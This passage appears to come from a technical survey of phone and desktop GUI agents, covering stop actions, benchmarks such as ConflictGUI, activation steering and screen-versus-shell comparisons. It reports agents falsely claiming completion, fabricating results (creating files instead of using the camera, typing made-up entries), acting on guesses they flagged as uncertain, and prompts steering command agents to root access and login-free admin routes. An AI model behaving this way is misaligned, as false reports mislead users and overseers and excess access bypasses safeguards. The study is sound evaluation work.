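An agent that taps the wrong button gets another screenshot and can often recover, but if it stops at the wrong moment, the loop ends and whatever state the device is in becomes the result.

An agent needs a way to end the loop, which otherwise goes on indefinitely. Without a stop action, a model that has just set the alarm could only tap, swipe, type or go home, and some of those actions could undo its work. OpenAI's computer tool has no stop action, so a model that replies with a question for the user ends the run in the same way as one that has finished.

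### Variants of the stop action

The simplest stop action has no fields. AppAgent's *exit* works this way, and so does the "done" output of OLLA, a desktop agent for blind users built and tested in *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026).

A status field, as in the five-action example, lets the model mark a task as "complete" or "impossible". Another field can give the reason, as in Xiaomi's list, which has fourteen types of failure.

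Agents write the same report in different forms. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, used these forms for five models that operate screens:

| Model | Report that a task is impossible |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | `terminate` with the status `failure` |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | `finished(content='failure')` |
| UI-Venus-1.5 | `Finished(content='failure')` |
| OS-Atlas | `IMPOSSIBLE` |
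| AgentCPM-GUI | `"STATUS":"impossible"` |

UI-TARS and UI-Venus use one action for both success and failure, and only the text inside it differs. An executor that reads just the action's name would record a refusal as a completed task.

Some models in the study refused through a different action, such as answering the user. Huang and colleagues counted these replies as refusals if they contained phrases like "cannot find" or "not visible". This method can misclassify a reply such as "The alarm is set, and I cannot find any other alarms", which reports a success. A separate status field removes the need to infer the outcome from the reply's wording.

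### Premature and missed stops

A premature stop ends the task before it is done. A missed stop means that the agent carries on after the task is done or has proved impossible. A status adds another possible error, because the agent can stop at the right moment and still report the wrong outcome:

| State of the task | Stops with "complete" | Stops with "impossible" | Carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
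| Unfinished but possible | premature stop | premature stop | correct |
| Finished | correct | wrong report | missed stop |
| Impossible | wrong report | correct | missed stop |

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its classification of agent failures, but lists loops separately. An agent that keeps tapping an unresponsive button halfway through a task is in a loop, but it has not missed a stop, because the task is unfinished.

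Even a small chance of a premature stop adds up over a long task. If the model wrongly stops with probability *e* at each of *n* steps, the chance that the run ends early is

P(early end) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If *e* is 1%, a model makes the right decision about stopping 99% of the time, but stopping errors alone can still make it fail about 18% of 20-step tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰). The failure rate is about 10% for ten steps and about 45% for 60.

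Unlike stopping too early, missing a stop leaves the agent another chance to stop at the next step. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of recognising a finished task at each step. It then carries on for at least one step in 20% of runs, but has still not stopped after three chances in only 0.8%. The delay matters little if the extra actions are harmless, but if the agent taps the switch it has just turned on, that one extra step ruins the result.

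### How often agents stop at the wrong moment

Eight blind people used OLLA on their own Windows computers for three weeks. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 programs, including Word and Excel, and GPT-5 chose the actions. Kodandaram and colleagues later repeated the commands with four other models, and four people judged each attempt. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands and got partway through another 34.3%.

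Termination failures occurred in 76 of those 431 partly completed attempts (17.6%), and in 410 of 2,148 (19.1%) across all five models. This category includes agents that stopped too early and agents that carried on without changing anything or kept repeating an action, so it does not show which error was more common. The 76 cases make up 6% of all GPT-5's attempts, but the true share may be higher because the researchers classified some endless loops as complete failures, which are not in the count.

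In one Excel task, the agent created a new sheet as requested but did not write "done". It kept activating the new-sheet control, adding another sheet each time. Each action was valid and worked as intended, so neither a format check nor a check for missed clicks would have caught the problem.

Agents also stopped before finishing the task. One agent, asked to save a Word document as a PDF, opened the export menu and chose the PDF format but never clicked Save. In another Word task, an agent failed to find the custom margin settings and wrongly reported that they did not exist. OLLA announces completion aloud, but a blind user cannot glance at the screen to check whether the announcement is true.

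The errors look different in longer tasks. Guo, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System*, tested agents on phone tasks that combine several smaller ones. They set each step limit at about twice the number of steps a person needed. On 50 tasks in apps such as calendars and expense trackers, the runs ended as follows:

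| Agent | Task completed | Stopped too early | Reached the step limit | Ended as "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 50% | 34% | 16% | 0% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 30% | 34% | 34% | 0% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 26% | 36% | 8% | 30% |
| OS-Atlas-7B-Pro | 2% | 20% | 72% | 0% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 6% | 8% | 84% | 2% |

Malformed output ended the few remaining runs. The first three agents used GPT-4o, a large general-purpose model, and the other two were small models trained to operate screens. The GPT-4o agents stopped too early in about a third of their runs. The small models reached the step limit in most of their runs.

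OS-Atlas often kept acting after it had completed the task. When asked to turn on Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, it could tap the switch repeatedly, turning the setting on and off. If the setting is off at the start and the tapping continues until the step limit, the setting ends up on only if the number of taps is odd.

However, an agent can reach the limit without missing a stop. UI-TARS often switched back and forth between two parts of a task without finishing either, so it had not reached a point where it should have stopped. Mobile-Agent-E's "impossible" verdicts also need careful interpretation, because Guo and colleagues included in this column runs that its software ended after repeated identical or unsuccessful actions.

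All five agents are now old, and a current model would do better on these tasks. But more recent models still have trouble with instructions they should refuse.

### ConflictGUI: instructions that should end in a refusal

Huang and colleagues built a test called ConflictGUI from three collections of recorded phone tasks. Each recorded step supplied a screenshot, an instruction and the correct action. Two models, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrote the instructions so that each contained exactly one conflict, and explained that conflict in a sentence. Two people checked every rewritten instruction and revised or discarded the faulty ones. A third person then reviewed 100 instructions of each main type and approved 95 of one type and 98 of the other.

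One main type contradicts itself, so the model can detect the problem without looking at the screen. The other makes sense on its own but does not match the screenshot:

| Type | What conflicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself | Action and restriction | Click the Outlook icon without touching the screen |
| Contradicts itself | Action and purpose | Click the BBC News icon to send an email |
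| Contradicts itself | Two properties of the target | Click the circular button that is square |
| Contradicts the screen | Appearance | Click the red app icon, when the icon is blue |
| Contradicts the screen | State | Add the second product to the cart, when there is only one |
| Contradicts the screen | Content | Choose the item under $500, when the only item costs $842.03 |

The researchers set aside 300 instructions of each main type to develop their method. The test used 822 instructions that contradict themselves, 874 that contradict the screen and 1,800 feasible ones. Each item was a single step. The model had to match the recorded action on feasible items, and had to terminate and report failure on conflicting ones. Clicks were scored generously. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide, a click could be about 150 pixels too far to the side and still count.

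Eight of the ten models scored above 70% on feasible instructions. But the average score on conflicting instructions was below 10%, even though the models could terminate. On average, they responded to more than 70% of the conflicting instructions with the same kind of action that the original, feasible instruction required.

Huang and colleagues distinguish two patterns in the models' reasoning. In the first, the model never questions the instruction. When told to click a calculator's AC button to save the results, one model clicked it because it was visible, although AC normally clears the input. In the second, the model notices the conflict and acts anyway. A model asked to open a 1024 by 1024 pixel canvas in a drawing app noted that no option had that size, then clicked the nearest one, 1920 by 1920.

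### What one extra instruction changes

The researchers then added an instruction to verify that each request was logically sound and matched the screen, and to terminate with a failure status if it did not. The table shows scores without and with this feasibility prompt:

| Model | Feasible | Contradicts itself | Contradicts the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.22% → 76.22% | 4.38% → 50.61% | 1.14% → 48.40% |
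| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.70% → 67.23% | 31.46% → 58.51% | 11.50% → 42.16% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.39% → 76.61% | 9.37% → 46.96% | 7.44% → 36.61% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.61% → 77.22% | 5.23% → 23.84% | 5.03% → 23.57% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.61% → 73.78% | 0.85% → 2.19% | 1.95% → 4.00% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84.22% → 84.22% | 0.24% → 0.85% | 0.23% → 0.80% |

GPT-5 improved by more than 46 points on both types of conflict and did no worse on feasible instructions. It could evidently detect many of the conflicts, but did not check for them or act on them by default. Developers who use such a model can therefore gain a lot by adding one sentence to the prompt, although GPT-5 still mishandled about half of the conflicts.

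The prompt had little effect on some of the specialised models. AgentCPM-GUI had the highest score on feasible instructions but almost never refused, with or without the prompt. Huang and colleagues suggest that the training of such models may emphasise actions the device can carry out. A model that has seen few recordings end in a refusal is unlikely to refuse, even when refusal is on its list of actions.

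### ConflictGuard: steering the model towards stopping

Huang and colleagues developed ConflictGuard, which combines the feasibility prompt with a change inside the model. As a model processes its input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these activations just before the model wrote its action, using pairs of feasible and conflicting instructions. For each type of conflict, they used the differences within the pairs to calculate the main direction in which the activations shift when an instruction contains that conflict.

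They also needed a direction in the model's activations that leads from acting to stopping. To find it, they gave the model the same feasible instruction with two ready-made replies, one that ended the task with a failure status and one that clicked a placeholder point. The difference between the two sets of activations gave this direction.

When the agent is running, the software measures how closely the current activations *h* align with the conflict direction *d*:

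s = cos(h, d)

The cosine is 1 if the two point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. If *s* exceeds a threshold for either type of conflict, the software adds the stopping direction *v*, multiplied by a strength *α*, to the activations of several layers:

h′ = h + αv

If *s* stays below both thresholds, the software leaves the activations alone. Because the method changes a model's internal numbers, developers can use it only with models whose weights they can run themselves. The researchers applied it to five such models:

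| Model | Feasible: before → after | Conflicting, average of both types: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% → 76.4% | 8.4% → 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.2% → 70.8% | 11.4% → 70.1% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.6% → 71.4% | 1.4% → 55.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75.0% → 70.4% | 8.2% → 45.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.6% → 76.8% | 5.1% → 44.4% |

On average, correct refusals rose from 6.9% to 58.6%, while accuracy on feasible instructions fell from 75.8% to 73.1%. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often users give conflicting instructions. If both kinds of error are equally bad and *c* is the share of conflicting instructions, the gain equals the loss when

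51.7 × c = 2.6 × (1 − c)

This gives a *c* of about 4.8%, so if fewer than about one instruction in 21 contained a conflict, the steering would cause more errors than it prevents. Almost half of the instructions in the test contained a conflict, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. But a wrong action can be much worse than an unnecessary refusal.

The threshold is essential for preserving accuracy on feasible instructions. When the researchers applied the stopping direction to every input, that accuracy fell from 70.8% to 46.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 76.8% to 29.2% for UI-TARS. Applying the direction too strongly could also damage the output format, so that the model selected the terminate action but wrote it in a form the executor could not read.

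As an alternative to steering, the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,200 examples, half of them conflicts. The trained model refused 88.9% of the instructions that contradict themselves, compared with 69.0% for the steered model. But it refused only 48.6% of the instructions that contradict the screen, compared with 71.2% for the steered model.

A smaller experiment used 50 feasible tasks and 50 impossible ones in which the problem appeared only after several steps, like the missing canvas size. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly ended 2% of the impossible tasks on its own, 12% with the prompt and 36% with ConflictGuard. The version trained on examples also ended 2%. ConflictGuard had little effect on the feasible tasks, as the overall scores imply that the model completed 24 of them with it and 25 without. Recognising an impossible task midway was still much harder than refusing a faulty instruction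 at a single step.

### When a refusal is itself premature

ConflictGUI counts termination as the only right answer to a conflict, but a user might prefer a different response. Someone who asks for the red mail icon when the icon is blue has probably misremembered the colour, and would want the agent to open the app or ask. Ending the task there would annoy the user, even though the test would count it as correct.

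One of the researchers' own examples of success shows the same difficulty. The user asked the agent to click the "Returns Accepted" tab, but a pop-up was covering it. Without ConflictGuard, UI-Venus tried to click the covered tab anyway. With ConflictGuard, it reasoned that it had to close the pop-up first by clicking Cancel, but then ended the task because it could not click the tab on the current page. This counts as a correct refusal for a single step, but in a full task it would be a premature stop, since one more tap could have closed the pop-up.

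The results are therefore good evidence that models rarely refuse on their own, and that a prompt or steering can make them refuse much more often. They are weaker evidence that the models have learned to tell a real obstacle from a temporary one. Models that could write freely also tended to act instead of refusing, so this tendency is separate from any effect constrained decoding may have on declining, which Lee studied with a list of tools.

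### Step limits

Software outside the model can end a run when the model does not. The simplest method is a step limit, which only requires the executor to count steps. The limit will eventually stop an agent that keeps adding Excel sheets, but it does not show whether the task is done.

The right step limit is hard to choose. In *Coati*, Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared their own phone agent with three others on AndroidWorld, using the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the benchmark's official limits. These allow about ten steps for a simple task, whereas the other agents' usual settings allow up to about 120. Most of the other agents' failures were runs that the limit cut off. Their developers had reported success rates of around 90%, but the best of the three reached 77.6% in this comparison. Part of that gap arose instead because some of the earlier successes came from changing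 apps' databases directly, which this comparison did not credit.

A low step limit cuts off slow runs that would have succeeded, while a high one gives a confused agent more time to do damage. With 120 steps, the agent that kept switching Bluetooth on and off could have tapped the switch more than a hundred times. A developer may want a limit that depends on the task, as in AndroidWorld.

### Counting failures in a row

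An executor can also end a run, or force a change of approach, when the agent keeps failing in the same way. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* describes an agent that had to save a recording under a given name. It noticed that it had typed the wrong name and tried to delete it with 13 identical taps on the backspace key. The text did not change, and the run ended at the 20-step limit. A simple counter could have detected the repetition after three or four taps.

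Coati's VerifyLoop, a part of the agent's software that checks each action and each claim of completion, contains such a counter. It adds one to the count when three conditions hold:

- The agent repeats the same type of action on the same target.
- The screen is the same as at the previous attempt.
- VerifyLoop has judged the attempt a failure, or found that the agent has strayed into a screen that does not fit the task.

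Any successful action resets the count to zero. Waiting and taking a screenshot leave it unchanged, so an agent cannot avoid the rule by pausing between attempts.

These conditions are strict because a looser rule can itself cause premature stops. In an earlier full trial, Coati succeeded on 72.4% of the tasks, and in 14 of its 32 failures it stopped early with steps left. Ying and colleagues then introduced the same-target rule, made the agent wait for apps to finish opening and changed how it set sliders. With all three changes, Coati solved nine of the tasks it had failed, and it still solved all ten of the previously solved tasks that they reran. Han's rule for ending stalled runs of WebFovea, described earlier, had a similar drawback.

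Counting failures cannot catch every loop. In the Excel case, each click succeeded and changed the screen, so the count would have stayed at zero. The Bluetooth switch is similar, because every second tap turns it on, as the task requires. To detect these loops, the software has to compare the agent's actions with the task as well as with the screen.

*CANDID* (2026) describes a method in which a model makes this comparison. The model checks for visible progress and repeated actions, and if it detects a loop, the software's next prompt to the agent includes a list of actions to avoid. This can also cover actions that succeed but are pointless. However, the agent can still repeat a listed action because the executor does not enforce the list.

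### Checking a claim of completion

The most direct remedy for a premature stop is to check that the task is done before accepting "complete" and ending the run. In the earlier 20-step example, a check that rejected three quarters of the wrong stops would reduce early endings from 18% to about 5%.

Developers can run such a check at different times. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) has the model decide at the start of every step whether the task is done, has failed or should continue, using only what is visible. If the model is uncertain, it must take an action that provides more evidence before deciding. *CANDID* follows this example, but its completion check runs only when the agent proposes to stop, and it rejects ambiguous claims. This check needs fewer calls, but it cannot catch a missed stop because it doesn't run unless the agent claims to be finished.

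Coati also checks only when the agent claims to have finished. A light model compares the values in the task with the current screen and with the last screen of every other app the agent used. If the claim fails the check, the agent gets the reason and continues. If the check cannot run, for instance because the model times out, Coati reports the task as "unverified". In an earlier version, two of 116 checks timed out, and Coati reported both tasks as done.

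Ying and colleagues tested Coati on all 116 AndroidWorld tasks, once without VerifyLoop and three times with it:

| Measure | Without VerifyLoop (one trial) | With VerifyLoop (three trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of completion that were false | 9 of 112 (8.0%) | 16 of 299 accepted claims (5.4%) |
| Success rate | 89.7% | 86.5% on average (89.7%, 87.1% and 82.8%) |

The share of false completions fell by about a third, but this drop of 2.7 points is about as large as its standard error, so chance could explain it. The average success rate was lower with VerifyLoop, which may also be due to chance, since its three trials differed by up to seven points.

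Over the three trials, the check rejected 61 of the agent's claims that a task was finished. The agent went on to solve 40 of those tasks and reported failure in the other 21. Many of the rejected claims were probably true, so the check may have rescued fewer than 40 tasks. If all 61 had been false, the agent would have made about 26 false claims per trial, counting those the check missed, compared with nine in the trial without VerifyLoop.

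The success rates correspond to about 301 successful runs out of 348, but only 283 runs had a completion that was both accepted and correct. In roughly 18 runs, the phone seems to have reached the right state without Coati reporting a verified success. A strict check reduces false reports of success, but it adds steps and causes some false reports of failure.

### Evidence that the screen does not show

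An agent's check that it has finished a task is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* describes an agent that stopped without such evidence. GPT-5.5, working through the phone agent MobileAgent, had to set the screen brightness to maximum. It opened the notification panel and swiped where it expected the brightness slider, although the screenshot showed no slider. It noted that the swipe should have set the brightness to maximum and stopped. The automatic check gave it no credit.

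A completion check that looked for a full slider would probably have caught this error. But Coati failed the same task in all three trials because its tap at the end of the slider left the brightness just short of the maximum, even though the bar looked full. No screen showed the difference, so a check would have to use something other than screenshots, such as the brightness value in the system settings.

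The camera task had a similar problem. In two of three trials, the shutter did not respond to Coati's tap, but the check still accepted Coati's claim that it had taken a photo because the viewfinder looks the same before and after one. The number of files in the photo folder would have shown whether a photo had been taken.

When a list is too long for one screen, a check can wrongly accept or reject an agent's claim to have finished. One task was to hide every listing marked "Sold" in a test marketplace app. The agent hid one of six and claimed to have finished, and the check accepted the claim because the other five were further down the page. In another run of a repetitive task, the agent did everything correctly, but the check rejected its claim three times because no single screen showed all six items.

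Ying and colleagues addressed this by having ordinary software carry out simple repetitions. The model plans the action once, and the software applies it to each item and records which items it has handled and whether it reached the end of the list. The completion check receives that record along with the screenshots. With this change, the agent hid every sold listing in all five runs.

Such records depend on the executor having access to more information than the model does. They work best when the software is set up to count specific things, such as hidden listings or saved files. For a request like "tidy up my notes", there is no setting or list to compare with the agent's claim.

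### What the stop action contributes

A required stop action gives the run a definite end, and a status field records the outcome the agent reports so that other software can use it. Coati needed that report in order to reject it, and the researchers needed it to count false completions, which they did by comparing reports with the actual state of the phone. If the stop action had no status field, they could not have distinguished a false report of success from an accurate report of failure.

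Giving an agent a stop action does not ensure that it will stop when it should. GPT-5 could terminate throughout the ConflictGUI test, but it refused 4% of the self-contradictory instructions under its ordinary prompt and 51% when the prompt asked it to check the instructions first.

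## Screen actions compared with shell commands

Screen agents and agents that write shell commands both have to decide when to stop, but only screen agents have to find buttons. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* compares the two designs on phones. One group of agents could only operate the screen, while the other could only write commands and never saw a screenshot.

In one example, the task is to delete the video `backup_funny_zebra.mp4` from the Movies folder. The screen agent takes seven steps to open the Files app, reach the folder, search for the video, delete it and confirm. The command agent takes three, which would look roughly like this:

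```
adb shell ls /sdcard/Movies
adb shell rm /sdcard/Movies/backup_funny_zebra.mp4
adb shell ls /sdcard/Movies
```

The first command lists the files, the second deletes the video, and the third lists the files again to check that it is gone.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PhoneHarness*, send taps and swipes through adb too, but the executor writes those commands, not the model.

### Code as actions in 2024

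Researchers had compared code with lists of actions before, but not for operating a screen. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 17 models 82 tasks, such as planning a trip, that typically required several tools. The models either called one tool at a time, in JSON or a fixed text format, or wrote Python code that could call the same tools. A single code action can pass one tool's result to the next or repeat a call for every item in a list.

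The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It needed 5.5 rounds on average with code, 7.6 with JSON and 7.7 with text. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. In a separate test where each task required only one call, code came first for only eight models, so much of code's advantage seems to come from combining calls.

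A tap is also a single call with fixed fields, so the same argument suggests that commands should beat screen actions on repetitive tasks. But Wang and colleagues tested only models that are now old, and in every format they gave the models tools made for the tasks.

### Results on AndroidWorld and MobileWorld

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* tested three coding agents, programs that let a language model work in a terminal, with four models. The agents saw only the task and the text their commands returned. Their prompt explained how Android stores data but gave no information about particular apps or tasks. It also forbade screenshots, taps and key presses.

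The screen agents were three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, two of which had been trained on phone tasks. The same automatic checks applied to all agents, and each had three runs with different random details. The tests used AndroidWorld and 117 tasks from MobileWorld, a benchmark whose tasks take about twice as many steps as AndroidWorld's and more often involve several apps.

| Agent | Type | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
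|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | commands | 71.8% | 51.9% |
| mini-swe-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | commands | 70.7% | 43.6% |
| Terminus-2 with GPT-5.3 Codex | commands | 63.2% | 36.2% |
| Terminus-2 with MiniMax M2.7 | commands | 55.2% | 16.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | screen | 69.3% | 43.2% |
| MAI-UI-8B | screen | 68.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | screen | 57.8% | 13.3% |

On AndroidWorld, the best command agent led the best screen agent by 2.5 points, or about three tasks. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs, so the two are nearly tied. On MobileWorld, the lead was 8.7 points, or about ten tasks, which variation between runs does not easily explain.

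The best command agent also took almost as many steps as the best screen agent on AndroidWorld (15.2 compared with 15.5), so the file example is not typical. A command agent often has to find out where an app keeps its data and in what format before it can change anything. Reference solutions, which skip most of this search, took 3.7 steps on average.

The comparison includes only screen agents that the researchers could run themselves. Other developers had already reported higher scores, such as 77.6% on AndroidWorld for UI-Venus-1.5 and 63.2% on MobileWorld for Seed-2.0-Pro. The screen agent Coati, described in the previous section, later averaged 86.5% on AndroidWorld. The results show that shell commands are a workable way to operate a phone, but not that they are the best way.

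### What commands could not reach

The researchers also estimated how many of the tasks could be solved with shell commands. They had a model analyze earlier runs and propose a sequence of commands for each task, with up to five attempts. A solution had to pass the automatic check without using the checker's code or a known answer, and three outside professionals had to approve it. They found solutions for 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks (88.8%) and 101 of the 117 MobileWorld tasks (86.3%). A longer search might have found more.

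The remaining tasks include taking a photo, recording audio, drawing a picture and entering a time in the timer without starting it. On MobileWorld, shell commands also could not get a driving time from Google Maps or the total of a shopping cart, because these appeared only on the app's screen.

Some of these limits come from the text-only set-up rather than from the commands themselves. Four of the 13 AndroidWorld tasks require the agent to copy information from an image or video stored on the phone. A model that could view the file might do this without tapping the screen.

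The scores imply that GUI-Owl, the best of the three screen agents, solved about seven of the 13 excluded tasks on AndroidWorld and 12 of the 16 on MobileWorld. On the tasks that commands could solve, it scored lower than Claude Code with Opus 4.7: 71.6% against 80.9% on AndroidWorld, and 38.1% against 60.1% on MobileWorld. The overall results therefore depend partly on how many tasks of each kind a benchmark contains.

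### Tasks chosen to suit commands

Existing phone benchmarks may favour screen agents because their designers chose tasks that people can do by tapping. The researchers therefore wrote 45 new tasks for which they expected commands to work better. They tested three agents of each type, with a limit of 50 steps:

| Kind of task | Example | Screen agents | Command agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many items at once | Delete all .apk files in the Downloads folder | 33.3–56.7% | 73.3–76.7% |
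| Several conditions | List the expenses above my average | 20.0–40.0% | 56.7–86.7% |
| Totals and rankings | Name this month's three largest expense categories | 10.0–43.3% | 80.0–83.3% |
| Several apps | Did anyone text me during yesterday's meetings? | 0–11.1% | 25.9–48.1% |
| Hidden device state | Which apps may use my location? | 16.7% | 44.4–55.6% |
| All 45 tasks | | 22.2–33.3% | 60.7–68.9% |

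Every command agent beat every screen agent in every category. The command agents also took fewer steps, averaging 10.7 compared with 18.6. The gap was smallest in tasks with many items, since a screen agent can still delete files one by one if it has enough steps. But to find out who sent a text during a meeting, a screen agent has to remember times from the calendar while looking at the messages.

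With MiniMax M2.7 and only the shell, mini-swe-agent scored 57.2% on AndroidWorld, 12 points below GUI-Owl. On the new tasks, it scored 66.7%, 33 points above GUI-Owl. Neither model changed, so the shift of about 45 points in the gap between them comes from the choice of tasks.

That choice deliberately favoured commands. A language model generated the candidate tasks, and the researchers ensured that each could be solved with commands. Three phone users judged whether each request sounded realistic, and 45 of the 56 candidates remained. The tasks are therefore plausible, but the scores don't show how often people want such things done. A screen agent can also reach some of the "hidden" information. For example, Android's settings normally list the apps that are allowed to use the phone's location.

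Some checks are also lenient. The one for the question about above-average expenses only tests whether the answer includes the right names, so an agent that listed every expense would pass.

### How the agents failed

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to summarise failed runs on AndroidWorld, and clustering software to group similar summaries. Opus then assigned each group to a category. In a test on 60 runs, its choice among the three broadest classes matched the human judgement 56 times. With one category per failure, the shares were:

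| Category | Command agents | Screen agents |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the specification | 76.7% | 40.4% |
| Acting against its own reasoning | 14.0% | 0% |
| Stopping early | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Weak verification | 3.6% | 0% |
| Repeating steps | 0% | 35.9% |
| Unaware of termination | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers allowed several categories per failure, disobeying the specification was still the most common. It appeared in 87% of the command agents' failures and 73% of the screen agents'. The category covers any valid action that produces the wrong value or changes the wrong thing. Often, but not always, the agent had ignored part of the instruction.

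The most common example among command agents was writing to the wrong database (20.7% of failures). An agent might add a text message to Android's standard message store when the messaging app reads from a separate one. The command succeeds, but the message never appears in the app. A screen agent can't make this mistake, because it changes the data through the app.

Command agents also acted on guesses that they had identified as uncertain in their own reasoning. For example, an agent that did not know which number stands for high priority in a task app might write one anyway. In other runs, the agent sent Android a message with an invented name and took the reply `result=0` as proof of success, although the setting had not changed.

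In most cases of weak verification, the agent read back the database row it had just written, which confirms that the row exists but not that the app uses it. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a theoretical comparison of the two types of agent, argues that commands give clearer feedback than screenshots because an exit code indicates success or failure. But as these errors show, a command can run successfully without achieving what the user wanted.

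The most common failure among screen agents was repeating exactly the same action for 30 to 50 steps (27.3% of failures). In other failures, the agent answered a question immediately after opening an app, without reading the screen (11.8%), or filled in a dialog and reported success before pressing OK (9.0%).

Both types of agent also invented results. Some command agents created an image file or a recorded route directly instead of using the camera or the tracking app (8.2%). Some screen agents left an image of a receipt or recipe before it had fully opened, then typed made-up entries (11.8%).

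These patterns may reflect the models as much as the interface. Among the agents that used shell commands, the mix of failures depended mainly on the model and much less on the coding agent it ran in. The screen agents all used much smaller models, and in the tests by Guo and colleagues described earlier, small models that operated screens also kept acting until they reached the step limit.

### Why no agent seemed unaware that it had finished

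The study found no cases of "unaware of termination", its term for an agent failing to stop after completing a task. The researchers attribute this to the explicit *finish* or *submit* action that both types of agent had.

A finish action probably helps, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the desktop agent OLLA could write "done" and still kept adding Excel sheets after creating the one the user wanted. The classification method may also have hidden such cases. Each group of failures received one main category, so an agent that completed its task and then tapped the same button until the limit could be counted under repeated steps. The analysis also covers only failed runs, so it would miss a late stop that did no harm.

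### Four tools that mainly helped one model

Commands can also fail because of how they are written. A command sent through adb often passes through one shell on the computer and another on the phone, and both interpret quotation marks. In one task, GPT-5.3 Codex had to save a note that mentioned "Cafe L'amour" and took seven steps to get the apostrophe into the file.

The researchers therefore added four tools: *sql* for databases, *read-file*, *write-file* and *find-files*. The *write-file* tool encodes the text before it reaches a shell, so Codex could save the note with one call. The whole task then took seven steps instead of 17 before the finish action.

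These were the success rates on AndroidWorld:

| Coding agent | Model | Shell only | With the four tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| mini-swe-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | GPT-5.3 Codex | 49.7% | 61.5% |
| mini-swe-agent | MiniMax M2.7 | 57.2% | 58.3% |
| Terminus-2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 59.8% |
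| Terminus-2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 63.2% |
| Terminus-2 | MiniMax M2.7 | 55.2% | 55.2% |

Codex gained 11.8 and 14.3 points, while no other configuration changed by more than 1.4. The researchers conclude that such tools help weaker models. But MiniMax M2.7, which also scored well below Claude Sonnet 4.6 with mini-swe-agent, gained almost nothing, so Codex may instead have had particular trouble with quotation marks.

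The tools also changed how Codex failed. Early stopping fell from 26% to 12% of its failures, while acting against its own reasoning rose by 12 percentage points and weak verification by nine. Codex had fewer failures in total, which accounts for part of these increases. Still, some runs that had previously ended in shell errors now got far enough to fail in other ways.

The four tools have fixed names and arguments, like an action vocabulary, but the agents could still run other shell commands. A developer can therefore use structured actions to prevent formatting errors without limiting what the agent can do. The gain for Codex is evidence only that structured actions prevent these errors.

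### The same model on both sides

The main comparison was between frontier models that wrote commands and much smaller models that operated the screen. When the same model does both, the advantage of commands largely disappears. On MobileWorld's public leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 56.4% working from screenshots, compared with the 51.9% it achieved with commands. The software around the model differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

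Two studies of desktop tasks support the same conclusion. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, used 440 tasks, with the same starting state and checks for agents using screen actions and agents using shell commands. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, used 343 tasks in applications they considered suitable for commands.

| Study | Model | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
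| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| Wei and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 67.2% |

The large gaps in the first study are partly due to a lack of suitable commands. Its command agents could change files only through a prepared set of commands for each application, and these covered just 37.6% of what the checks tested. When Zhou and colleagues added the missing commands, GPT-5.5's score rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They used the checks to decide what to add, so the new score is an upper estimate.

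When Wei and colleagues also allowed ordinary shell commands and Python scripts, the gap in success rate was only 5.8 points. The command agent took 141 seconds per task, compared with 622 for the screen agent. A developer might accept a slightly lower success rate for that speed, depending on how serious the failures are.

### The access each agent needs

A screen agent needs permission to see the screen and tap anything on it. This access is already broad, because it includes every app the user is logged in to. But the agent still has to go through each app's own screens, including its warnings, password prompts and permission requests.

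The command agents in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* could bypass these screens. On MobileWorld, they worked on an emulated phone with root access, which lets a program read and change every app's private files. Their prompt also included a note that the servers behind the apps usually had an administrative route without a login, and an instruction to prefer it to guessing passwords. An ordinary phone protects apps' private files from other programs, and a real messaging service would not give a user's agent administrative access.

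The command scores therefore apply to an unusually open device. Some would probably be lower on an ordinary phone, though the researchers did not test this. Commands that use official interfaces, such as the alarm intent in the first section, would still work where the app supports them.

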